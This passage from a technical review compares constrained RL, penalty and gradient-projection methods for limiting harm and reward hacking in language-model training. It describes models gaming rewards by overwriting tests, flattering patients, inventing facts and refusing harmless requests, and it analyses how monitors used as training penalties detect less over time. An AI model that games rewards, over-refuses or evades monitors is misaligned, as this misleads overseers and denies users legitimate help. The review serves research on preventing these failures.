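| Li, Kooij and Spaan | 10, but 1 for driving | Separate settings for each benchmark | Mostly recommended settings, with two methods modified |

Only Stooke and colleagues tried different values for the main setting of their baseline. In the other comparisons with reported settings, the new method received at least some tuning that its competitors did not.

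The comparison between CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian is still fairly informative because both use the same starting value and learning rate for the multiplier, and CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian when its correction strength, α, is zero. The difference in their results therefore comes from the correction and the choice of α. With a rule that sets α automatically, CSPO kept to the limit about as well as it did with tuned values, but the rule did not consistently improve the reward.

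SB-TRPO had a less visible advantage in being allowed 50 iterations to calculate each update, while CPO and the other trust-region methods had 15 by default. The search over β is less worrying, because values from 0.6 to 0.9 produced a smooth trade-off between reward and safety, and most baselines fell below it. However, default settings that other researchers chose for positive limits may not suit a limit of zero.

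Li, Kooij and Spaan wrote their own version of the competing method ORAC because its code was not public. They could not find stable settings for the original design on the velocity and driving tasks, so they rebuilt it with their own cost predictors. The comparison is therefore a better test of their exploration rule than of ORAC. They also cut the number of times CAL reuses its data from 20 to 1, arguing that the original setting made it too cautious when costs were sparse. The paper gives the velocity limit as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix, which makes those results hard to compare with other papers.

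### Differences from language-model training

The simulator detects every violation in these tasks, so none of the experiments tests what happens when a policy learns to fool a detector. Even with perfect detection, badly chosen costs can lead to unwanted behaviour. In early trials, Li, Kooij and Spaan assigned a lower cost to driving off the road than to a collision. The car learned to leave the road when a collision was likely, instead of learning to avoid collisions, so they gave both events the same cost.

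The networks are also tiny. The policy that Wagner and colleagues trained for Point Goal has two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 8,000 parameters, while Qwen3-4B has about 500,000 times as many. Solving for an exact trust-region step is practical for a network as small as the Point Goal policy, but these benchmarks don't show how well the approximations work for a model the size of Qwen3-4B.

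Most of the robots start with untrained policies that run into hazards by chance, so the benchmarks mainly test how well a method reduces an initially high rate of violations. Qwen3-4B started with almost no hacking, and the developers had to stop it from learning to hack. The velocity tasks are more similar to this, because a slow robot starts within the limit, and moving faster earns reward but can also break the limit. In the navigation tasks, touching a hazard earns no reward in itself.

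A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode is also far looser than most developers would accept for cheating or deception. The experiments with limits at or near zero are more relevant. On the harder tasks in those experiments, every method still exceeded the limit after training.

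## Language-model experiments with learned cost models

A chatbot's harmful answers cannot be counted as exactly as collisions in a simulator, so an experiment with a language model tests the training method and the learned cost model together. The result also depends on who judges harm in the final evaluation.

### Two models and one limit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and RL then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

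Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better than a refusal does, but it is also more harmful. The constrained version of RLHF therefore trains two models: a reward model R̂ for helpfulness and a cost model Ĉ for harm. The limit applies only to the second:

maximise E( R̂(x, y) ) − β KL(π, π₀) subject to E( Ĉ(x, y) ) ≤ d

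Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the usual KL penalty. Both learned models score only finished answers, so the problem is a CMDP in which the cost comes at the last step.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They started from Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds. In each round the current model wrote three to six answers to every prompt. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Separate rankings made the task clearer. The workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harm, compared with 62% when they had to combine the two.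 From the second round on, researchers added prompts they had written to provoke harmful answers from the latest model.

The cost model learned from both the rankings and the labels. If A is the more harmful answer in a pair and B the less harmful one, the loss for that pair is

−log σ( Ĉ(A) − Ĉ(B) ) − log σ( s_A Ĉ(A) ) − log σ( s_B Ĉ(B) )

where s is +1 for an answer with a harmful label and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model the ranking. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a limit on the average would mean nothing. The other two terms fix this by placing zero at the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

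Dai and colleagues would have preferred to keep every answer at or below zero, but they considered this too difficult for RL and limited the average instead. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. They updated the Lagrange multiplier on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ( m − d )

where m is a moving average of the cost model's scores. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes the speed of the response depend on λ. With α = 0.04, the value in the later rounds, and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ needs 13 updates to rise from 1 to 10 but about 114 to rise from 0.1 to 1. A multiplier that has drifted down during a long safe period is therefore slow to react to a new violation, and the moving average adds a further delay. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that handle images as well as text.

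Crowdworkers labelled 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The model's Elo rating, based on head-to-head comparisons by human raters, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains come from three rounds of new prompts and labels as well as from the constraint, so they don't isolate the constraint's effect.

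In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues trained models on the fixed combination R̂ − νĈ, using seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100, and GPT-4 compared their answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

In theory, some fixed weight should have done equally well, because the KL penalty curves the objective, as the entropy bonus did in the shortcut example. The right weight may have been between two of the seven values tested, or a changing multiplier may help the model learn even if it doesn't lead to a better optimum. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it supports using constraints in practice, because none of the weights tried in the seven training runs matched the learned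 multiplier.

### Errors in the Safe RLHF cost model

On test data, the first-round cost model correctly classified 95.6% of answers as safe or harmful. Accuracy fell to 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two rounds, when the data included the adversarial prompts. The cost model's final error rate of about 14% is much larger than the final harm rate of 2.45%, so only the human labels could establish the harm rate. Chittepu and colleagues point out that Safe RLHF provides no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, so they added a high-confidence test.

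*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a more serious problem with the Safe RLHF cost model. On 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF's own test data, the model flagged all 534 harmful answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its overall accuracy was therefore 58%, far below the figures Dai and colleagues reported. The two papers may have used different data or converted scores to labels in different ways, so the true rate of false flags is uncertain. Individual words seem to cause some of the false flags. For example, the model gave a high cost to a refusal to help a user get into government databases, apparently because the refusal called the request "dangerous" and "unethical".

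The paper attributes the problem to the ranking term in the loss. K answers to a prompt give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. In its example, one safe answer has a fixed score of −0.9, and annotators consistently rank a second safe answer as slightly more harmful. With five answers, the score that minimises the loss for the second answer is about +0.1, which is on the harmful side of zero.

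This explanation doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both labels again in every comparison, so the labels keep the same weight relative to the comparisons however many answers there are. With this weighting, the best score for the second answer is −0.45, which counts as safe. Dai and colleagues also tested a cost signal from a safety classifier that used no rankings, and it reduced harm much less than their combined cost model. The false flags may well be real, but the number of comparisons is probably not the cause.

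### Limits where a reward model stops being useful

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to bring each reward to its "proxy point" without going past it. A reward model tracks quality only up to this point, and beyond it higher scores go with worse text.

They trained GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the real next line. The other used a classifier to check whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. They evaluated the results with an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity instead of human ratings.

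To find the proxy points, the researchers trained models on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and evaluated them at intervals. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. Because the rewards are correlated, training on one also changes the other, so the researchers fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all ten runs, as a function of both rewards, and took the limits from its highest point. These limits led to better results than the two separate peaks.

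They then compared several ways of using the limits with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RL algorithm:

| Method | What training maximises | Requirement for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty | None |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | At most the proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | At least the proxy point |
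| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Exactly the proxy point |

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO looks like the most natural use of an upper limit, but it did worse. The researchers blame unstable training, which is plausible because the objective pushes the rewards up while the constraints hold them down. μ-PPO let the intent score rise past its proxy point, which may explain why it finished behind ξ-PPO.

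Steering the score to a target value from both sides makes sense here, because the text is worse when the score is too low or too high.

Fixed weights failed because they suited only one length of training. The researchers gave ordinary PPO the best weights from ten initial runs of 128,000 steps, but fixed weights don't stop a reward from passing its proxy point if training continues. When they trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO. However, ξ-PPO performed worse when the researchers set its limits 10% too high or too low.

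Finding the limits took as many runs as tuning the weights, so the researchers also tried to find them during a single run of 256,000 steps. They used Nelder–Mead, a gradient-free search method, to choose pairs of limits, and ξ-PPO to train the model to reach each pair before the next evaluation. This worked well for two rewards, but it still needs regular access to the true measure of quality, which for most developers means paying people to rate answers during training.

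### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

The cost model in Safe RLHF gives negative scores to safe answers, so safe answers can offset harmful ones under any limit on the average cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half of its answers are harmful.

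Even a stricter limit on average cost can allow many harmful answers. If every safe answer has a cost of −10 and every harmful one has a cost of 5, a limit of zero allows 67% of answers to be harmful, and Safe RLHF's later limit of −3 would still allow 47%.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make the model safer, because the model already met that limit. Training with their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), reduced the number of unsafe answers.

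RePO aims for a cost of zero or less on every answer. It replaces each cost with its positive part:

maximise E( R̂ ) − λ E( max(0, Ĉ) ) − β KL(π, π₀)

In the two-prompt example the costs become 0 and 5, so the safe answer no longer offsets the harmful one. RePO sorts each batch by the sign of the cost. Safe answers contribute only their reward to the update, while unsafe ones contribute the reward minus λ times the cost. Training therefore doesn't push safe answers to become even safer, which leaves more room to improve helpfulness.

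Because this amounts to a limit of zero, the multiplier λ can only rise, and Peng and colleagues cap it to keep the model from becoming too cautious. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO is an ordinary reward penalty on the rectified cost. Rectifying the cost prevents compensation, and a fixed penalty could use the same rectified cost. Costs of 0 or 1, as in the coding experiment, would also prevent it.

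Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on the Safe RLHF data and compared it with two other models that started from Alpaca-7B. One was the published model from Safe RLHF's first round. The other used SACPO, which learns directly from comparisons without fitting a reward or cost model:

| Model | Answers with an estimated cost of zero or less | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44.0% | – |
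| SACPO | 75.9% | −0.04 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| RePO | 96.1% | +1.01 |

The judge in this table is a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, so the second column shows estimated harm. GPT-4 also scored answers to these and other safety prompts, and it rated RePO above both alternatives. But it rated SACPO above Safe RLHF, while the cost model ranked Safe RLHF above SACPO. Peng and colleagues suggest that SACPO avoids learning the errors of a reward or cost model because it doesn't use one. The reversal is consistent with drift error, in which a policy trained against a cost model scores better with that kind of model than with an independent judge.

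Other recent methods change the constraint or avoid RL. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, not only the average, and SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

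### Returning to a fixed penalty

The June 2026 revision of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces both the cost model and the multiplier. The new cost model is LLaMA-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on 2,500 prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe. It outputs a probability of harm, so safe answers have no negative costs to offset harmful ones. The training objective is a rectified penalty on the average cost, with a fixed weight λ of 20.

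The rest of the training setup follows Safe RLHF. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers trained a policy for each combination and tested it on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the answers, and so did WildGuard, an external safety classifier:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe according to people | Safe according to WildGuard |
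|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| New | Rectified penalty | 91.5% | 93.5% |

According to the human evaluators, the new objective added 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. The new cost model added 14 points with the learned multiplier and 24 with the rectified penalty. With 200 prompts, each difference has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the smallest gain is only about twice its standard error. The other gains are clearer, and a biased judge is unlikely to explain the results because the human evaluators and WildGuard agreed. An earlier experiment on the researchers' own prompts showed the same pattern, with 64.0% safe answers for the original combination and 93.6% for the new one.

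This is good evidence that a better cost model matters at least as much as a better training objective. It is weaker evidence for rectification, because the penalty weight also changed. Safe RLHF's multiplier started at 0.5 or 1, far below the fixed weight of 20 used with the rectified penalty. The experiment did not test an unrectified penalty of the same weight, so the extra safety may come only from penalising harm more.

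Human evaluators also compared answers to 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the new model won 59% of the comparisons with Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. Against SACPO, it won 52% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. The abstract overstates these results by claiming about 60% on both qualities, because the model reached that level on only one quality against each baseline.

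### How far "certifiable" reaches

The word "certifiable" is based on a theorem about the best policy under the rectified penalty. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, that policy's average cost exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ. This guarantee is weaker than the exact-penalty theorem, under which the cost does not exceed the limit at all once the weight is above the true multiplier, but developers can use it without knowing that multiplier.

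The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be negative, the bound doubles to 2R_max/λ. The researchers clipped reward scores at ±50 and used λ = 20, so the bound lets the cost exceed the limit by 5, which guarantees nothing because the cost can never be more than 1. Even if all rewards were between 0 and 5, the bound would be 0.25. Reducing it to 0.01 would require λ = 500, and the researchers found that λ = 30 already made the model much less helpful.

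That loss of helpfulness is puzzling, because a rectified penalty should have the same optimum for every sufficiently large weight. A possible cause is in the list of training settings, which gives the limit d as −0.4 and −0.5. The cost is a probability and cannot be negative, so if these limits are literal, no policy could meet them. The penalty would then never switch off, and the method would be an ordinary reward penalty. The minus signs may instead come from Safe RLHF, which writes its limit as −d. In that case the true limits would be 0.4 and 0.5, and a policy could be certified with an average predicted probability of harm as high as 40% or 50%. The drop in helpfulness fits the literal reading better, though noisy training could also have caused it.

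The theorem also limits only the average of the learned cost, so "certifiable" describes the optimisation problem better than the model's behaviour. In the paper's data, the cost model rated 898 of 1,000 answers from the finished policy as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. A heavier penalty would do little to prevent such answers, because the cost model assigns them little cost. On JailbreakBench, 17 of 200 answers were unsafe.

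A second result in the paper comes closer to a guarantee for individual answers. For each prompt, the model generates ten answers and picks the one with the highest reward after a rectified penalty on that answer's own cost. If at least one answer is within the limit and the penalty is heavy enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit only slightly, if at all. Developers could get the same protection more simply by discarding every answer above the limit. In a test with 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe, compared with 49 when the researchers applied the procedure to Safe RLHF. But this guarantee also covers only the estimated cost, and choosing among ten answers tends to favour answers whose estimated cost is too low.

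### Removing, penalising or constraining a learned hack

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares penalising a learned quantity with constraining it. The method repairs a model that has already learned to exploit its reward model, and the main experiments use Llama-2-7B.

The method first reconstructs what RLHF rewarded. A network is given one answer from the RLHF-trained model and several from the original model, and learns to identify the RLHF-trained model's answer. Its score is high for whatever RLHF made more common. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, then splits this score into a sum of contributions from each feature. The researchers count a feature as a hacking feature if it raises the score and its contribution on known examples of hacking is more than two standard deviations above its normal level. The reconstructed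 reward is the sum of a clean part, R_clean, and a hacking part, R_hack.

With the reward divided in this way, the researchers retrained the model in three ways:

- Removal maximises R_clean and ignores R_hack.
- The penalty maximises R_clean − ηR_hack, with a fixed weight η.
- The constraint maximises R_clean while a learned multiplier keeps the average of R_hack below a limit, typically 10–20% of its original level.

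They tested three kinds of hacking. In the first, a known reward model stood in for true quality, so they could measure how far the exploited reward overstated it. The second was a bias towards long answers, and the third was refusing harmless requests:

| Training | True reward | Overstatement | Longer but worse answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RLHF | 3.52 | 1.86 | 42% | 23.4% |
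| Stronger KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 35% | 18.2% |
| Removal | 4.21 | 0.62 | 21% | 10.8% |
| Penalty on R_hack | 4.38 | 0.41 | 16% | 8.2% |
| Constraint on R_hack | 4.35 | 0.45 | 15% | 8.8% |

The penalty and the constraint gave nearly the same results, as theory predicts when the fixed weight is well chosen. Both did better than removing the reward for hacking. A likely reason is that training starts from a model that already hacks, and a KL penalty keeps it close to that model. Removing the reward takes away the incentive to hack, but nothing then pushes the model to stop. None of the three methods made the model less safe: it refused about 91% of harmful requests, compared with 90% before training.

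Beigi and colleagues describe the constraint as a guarantee that hacking stays below the limit once training converges. The guarantee applies to R_hack, which scores a hacked answer above a normal one 86–91% of the time, depending on the kind of hacking. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hack, so a new hack that relies on other features would not count towards the penalty or the limit.

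## Language-model experiments that project updates

Projection restricts the training step, so it can work even when hacking still earns more reward. Deng and colleagues tested this in RL. Most other language-model experiments use projection to stop one kind of training from damaging something the model already does well, such as following instructions or refusing harmful requests.

### Keeping only trusted directions

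Deng and colleagues first studied how a model's weights change during RL. They subtracted the starting value from each weight matrix and split the difference into simple pieces with singular value decomposition. Each piece responds to one pattern in a layer's input and adds one direction to the layer's output. The piece's singular value measures its size. In a run without hacking, the output direction of the largest piece changed little between updates 20 and 80, with an average similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. In a run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and some layers fell below 0.1.

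This doesn't prove that the drift causes hacking, since learning any new behaviour might change the direction, but it suggested a remedy. The researchers train the model briefly on clean examples, using supervised learning, and find the K largest output directions of the resulting weight change. These trusted directions form the columns of a matrix U. During RL, each gradient G becomes

G_new = U Λ Uᵀ G

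where the diagonal matrix Λ weights each direction by its share of the K singular values. K is called the rank.

Suppose a layer has three outputs, the first two are trusted with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and one column of the gradient is (3, 1, 2). The new column is (2.4, 0.2, 0). With rank 1, the only weight is 1, so the new column is (3, 0, 0).

Trusted-direction projection keeps only a few directions of an update, whereas the textbook projection rules remove only one forbidden direction. At rank 1, it keeps a single output direction in a matrix with 2,048 outputs. The method doesn't need a cost function or a detector, so it could slow down a hack that nobody has anticipated. But developers can't use it to set a limit on hacking, and it discards updates outside the trusted directions even if they would have reduced hacking.

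### Delayed hacking and the effect of rank

The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 24,379 mathematics problems. The prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. The researchers measured true reward on held-out problems without the loophole:

| Training | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
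| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary RL, the training reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 updates. After two epochs, or passes through the training problems, the model earned nothing without the loophole. The two baselines that smooth training only delayed this. With projection, true reward stayed between 0.51 and 0.53. All methods reached similar peaks, so the main benefit of projection was that the model kept its ability to solve problems.

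A higher rank gives the model more freedom to learn both the task and the hack. At rank 1, the model did not reach the hacking stage within 400 updates, while at ranks 5 and 10 it stayed free of hacking for only 200. If the stated batch size counts answers, as is usual, two epochs are about 190 updates, so the final results for ranks 5 and 10 come from just before hacking began. The experiment also can't show which rank preserves true reward best, because with 1,498 held-out problems each score has a standard error of about 0.013.

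We should expect a delay if projection weakens the push towards a hack without removing it. If each update multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.1, the hacking rate takes about 72 updates to rise from 0.1% to 50%. If projection removes 80% of that push, the same rise takes about 360 updates. Some push can remain because the method restricts only the output directions. The model can still learn to respond to new features of the prompt, including the loophole, as long as its response uses a trusted direction.

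Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary. They report early positive results from updating the trusted directions during training, which may help the model learn more of the task.

### Protecting general ability during safety training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use projection to preserve a model's general ability while it learns to avoid harmful answers. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), calculates one gradient on a small set of helpfulness examples and another on truthfulness examples. It converts these into perpendicular unit vectors u₁ and u₂ and removes both from the safety gradient g:

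g_new = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

This rule is two-sided, so it also discards any part of a safety update that would have improved general ability.

The researchers trained models on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows two safety tests, followed by tests of instruction-following (IFEval) and factual knowledge (SimpleQA). Higher scores are better on all four:

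| Model | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| After ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
| After training with OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| After ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| After training with OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.3 |

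On Qwen, OGPSA preserved almost all of the instruction-following ability with little reduction in safety. On Llama, it prevented about 60% of the loss in instruction-following but lost some of the safety gain.

The paper's headline measure makes the benefit look broader than it is. It averages the relative changes on ten tests, so even a small absolute change on SimpleQA, where scores are very low, has a large influence. On Llama, OGPSA raised this average from 19.7% to 33.0%. The increase in SimpleQA accuracy from 0.28% to 3.28% contributes 15.8 percentage points, more than the whole 13.3-point improvement.

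The protected directions also go out of date. In the DPO experiments, recalculating them every five updates gave a SimpleQA score of 3.35%. Never recalculating them gave 1.50%, about the same as without projection. In supervised training, computing the extra gradients increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

### Projecting only when gradients conflict

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on a user's task while teaching it to refuse harmful requests even when its most important safety neurons are switched off. It combines the task and safety gradients with a one-sided rule. If the gradients agree, it adds them unchanged. If their dot product is negative, it picks one at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other.

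In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned to classify the sentiment of short texts, and an attacker then disabled its safety neurons:

| Version | Task accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93% | 89% |
| NeuronGuard without projection | 59% | 80% |
| Both gradients corrected on conflict | 66% | 22% |
| One gradient corrected at random | 92% | 4% |

The task has two classes, so 59% is not far above guessing. NeuronGuard reduced accuracy more on grade-school mathematics, from 65% to 62% for Llama and from 65% to 58% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers did not test a version that projects at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether waiting for a conflict helps.

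Choosing at random which gradient to correct also does not guarantee progress on safety. Suppose the task gradient is (3, −2) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). Correcting the task gradient gives a combined step of (3, 1), which improves safety, but correcting the safety gradient gives about (3.46, −1.31), which makes it worse. A random choice may be acceptable when both objectives matter equally, but developers who want to enforce a limit should always correct the task gradient.

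### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary tasks can weaken its refusals even if the training data are harmless. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, address this with coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC). They record the inputs X that a layer receives when the original model refuses harmful prompts. They then project each weight change ΔW so that

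ΔW X ≈ 0

The layer therefore gives nearly the same output for those inputs, even after a large weight change. But training also alters other parts of the network, which can change the inputs. So CWAC also uses a sparse autoencoder to find internal features associated with refusal, and penalizes changes in them. Both parts of the method are two-sided, so they also resist changes that would strengthen refusals.

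After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 66% of harmful prompts, averaged over three tasks. With CWAC, it gave unsafe answers to 10%, and its task accuracy was slightly higher (87.8% versus 87.2%). Protection was weaker on Mistral-7B, where unsafe answers fell from 64% to 24%. Each of CWAC's two parts alone did better than most competing methods, and the combination did best.

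The most relevant test for reward hacking is one in which the training data contain examples of the unwanted behaviour. CWAC, which combines projection with a penalty, reduced unsafe answers from 73% to 10.5% on Llama-2-7B when 5% of the examples were harmful. When half were harmful, it still helped but left far more unsafe answers, reducing them from 82% to 31%.

### What changes in RL

These supervised experiments show that projection is practical for models with seven to nine billion parameters, and OGPSA's results suggest that developers need to recalculate the protected directions during training. Both findings should carry over to RL, but the amount of protection may differ, because supervised training uses a fixed set of examples, while an RL policy learns from its own outputs, including any hacks that projection fails to prevent.

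RL gradients also tend to be noisy. Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* that removing a conflicting component entirely can discard useful learning when the gradients are uncertain. They instead scale the component according to the noise in the two gradients. Another difference is that developers can collect examples of general ability or refusals in advance, but not of a hack that nobody has found.

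In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied projection during RL. They trained models with GRPO, using a safety classifier as the reward, and projected each gradient to keep the layers' responses to 1,000 general, mathematics and coding examples nearly unchanged. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful answers on the HarmBench test fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 74.8% to 75.1%. Llama3-8B-Instruct lost about three percentage points on an instruction-following test.

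GRPO without a KL penalty also made the models safer but reduced their general ability. Adding the penalty preserved ability but lost much of the safety gain, while projection largely avoided both problems. Using more reference examples helped projection preserve ability but restricted safety training more. These results are good evidence that two-sided projection can prevent side effects in RL. Reward hacking is a harder test because the unwanted behaviour earns reward.

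### A direct comparison of the two rules

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORD*, compare one-sided and two-sided projection in RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a shopping agent with two objectives: completing purchases, which earned reward, and imitating a teacher, a copy of the model with extra guidance in its prompt. They multiplied the teacher gradient by a small weight and projected one gradient to protect the other objective. The table gives the share of successful purchases:

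| Gradient that projection changes | When it applies | Teacher weight 0.001 | Teacher weight 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 55.8% | 56.8% |
| Teacher | On conflict | 59.4% | 61.9% |
| Teacher | Always | 62.7% | 61.3% |
| Reward | On conflict | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Reward | Always | 38.9% | 62.1% |

The last two rows are closest to a constraint on behaviour, because they change the reward gradient to protect something else. With the smaller weight, 0.001, the two-sided rule did far worse than the one-sided rule, possibly because it removes useful parts of the reward gradient even when the two objectives agree. Suppose the teacher gradient is (0, 1) before weighting and the reward gradient is (3, 2). At this weight, the one-sided rule gives a combined gradient of (3, 2.001), while the two-sided rule gives (3, 0.001). But by the same argument, the two-sided rule should also do worse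 at a weight of 0.005, where the two rules performed almost equally.

Each result comes from one training run. The one-sided rule for the teacher gradient, with a weight of 0.005, scored 61.9% in one set of runs and 55.6% in another. Only the drop to 38.9% is clearly larger than this variation, and it needs replication. Correcting both gradients on conflict gave 63.1% at the smaller weight and 58.9% at the larger one, so this version does not always perform as poorly as it did in NeuronGuard's experiment. *MCPDisCo* (2026) also corrects both gradients when training tool-using agents, but notes that this does not guarantee steady improvement.

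CORD tests how projection affects task success, and neither of its objectives measures an unwanted behaviour. None of these experiments compares the hacking rate under one-sided and two-sided projection. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) applies a one-sided rule to hacking in RL, but as a penalty on activations that point in a hacking direction. The penalty is one-sided because rewarding low scores along that direction could teach the model to suppress the score instead of the behaviour.

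## Experiments that train against learned monitors

When a model trains against a monitor, such as a probe or a language-model judge, a drop in flags can mean that the model behaves better or that the monitor detects a smaller share of the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can tell the two apart in test environments where they also know the true rate of that behaviour.

### Real and simulated monitors

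Wong and colleagues tested monitors on Qwen3-4B in three environments, with ten training runs per setting. The coding environment rewards overwriting tests. In a medical chat environment, an answer earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion, which encourages flattery. In the third, the model writes short biographies and is rewarded for including many facts, so it can earn more by inventing some.

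The experiments used two real monitors. One was a probe trained on data from outside the environment. The other was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, prompted to judge answers using a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. Each monitor had a threshold chosen to flag about 5% of honest answers. In the coding environment, each flag subtracted 3.0 points from the model's reward, as much as passing the tests added.

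Most of the coding runs still ended with the model hacking. After training against the judge, the model solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. After training against the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before training.

The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones at preventing hacking and preserving coding ability, even though the real monitors had been equally or more accurate before training.

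### Why random errors do less damage

With a simulated monitor that is 90% accurate, an honest attempt gets more reward on average than a hack. A hack gets 3.5 points but loses 3.0 of them nine times out of ten, which leaves an average of 0.8. An honest attempt gets 0.5 points for compiling. At the point in training where hacking usually starts to increase rapidly, the model solves about 35% of problems, which adds an average of 1.05. The monitor wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, which subtracts an average of 0.3 and leaves 1.25.

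The same calculation works for any monitor. Let s, u and λ be the catch rate, the false-flag rate and the penalty per flag, as before, and p the model's success rate when it works honestly. Honest work pays better if

λ(s − u) > 3(1 − p)

The earlier detector example was the case p = 0, where honest attempts never succeed. With λ = 3 and p = 0.35, the gap s − u has to exceed 0.65, so a monitor with random errors needs an accuracy above 82.5%. At 70% accuracy, a hack would receive a reward of 1.4 and an honest attempt only 0.65, so the policy still has an incentive to hack. The 70% monitor nevertheless matched or beat the real monitors, which shows how badly the real ones did during training.

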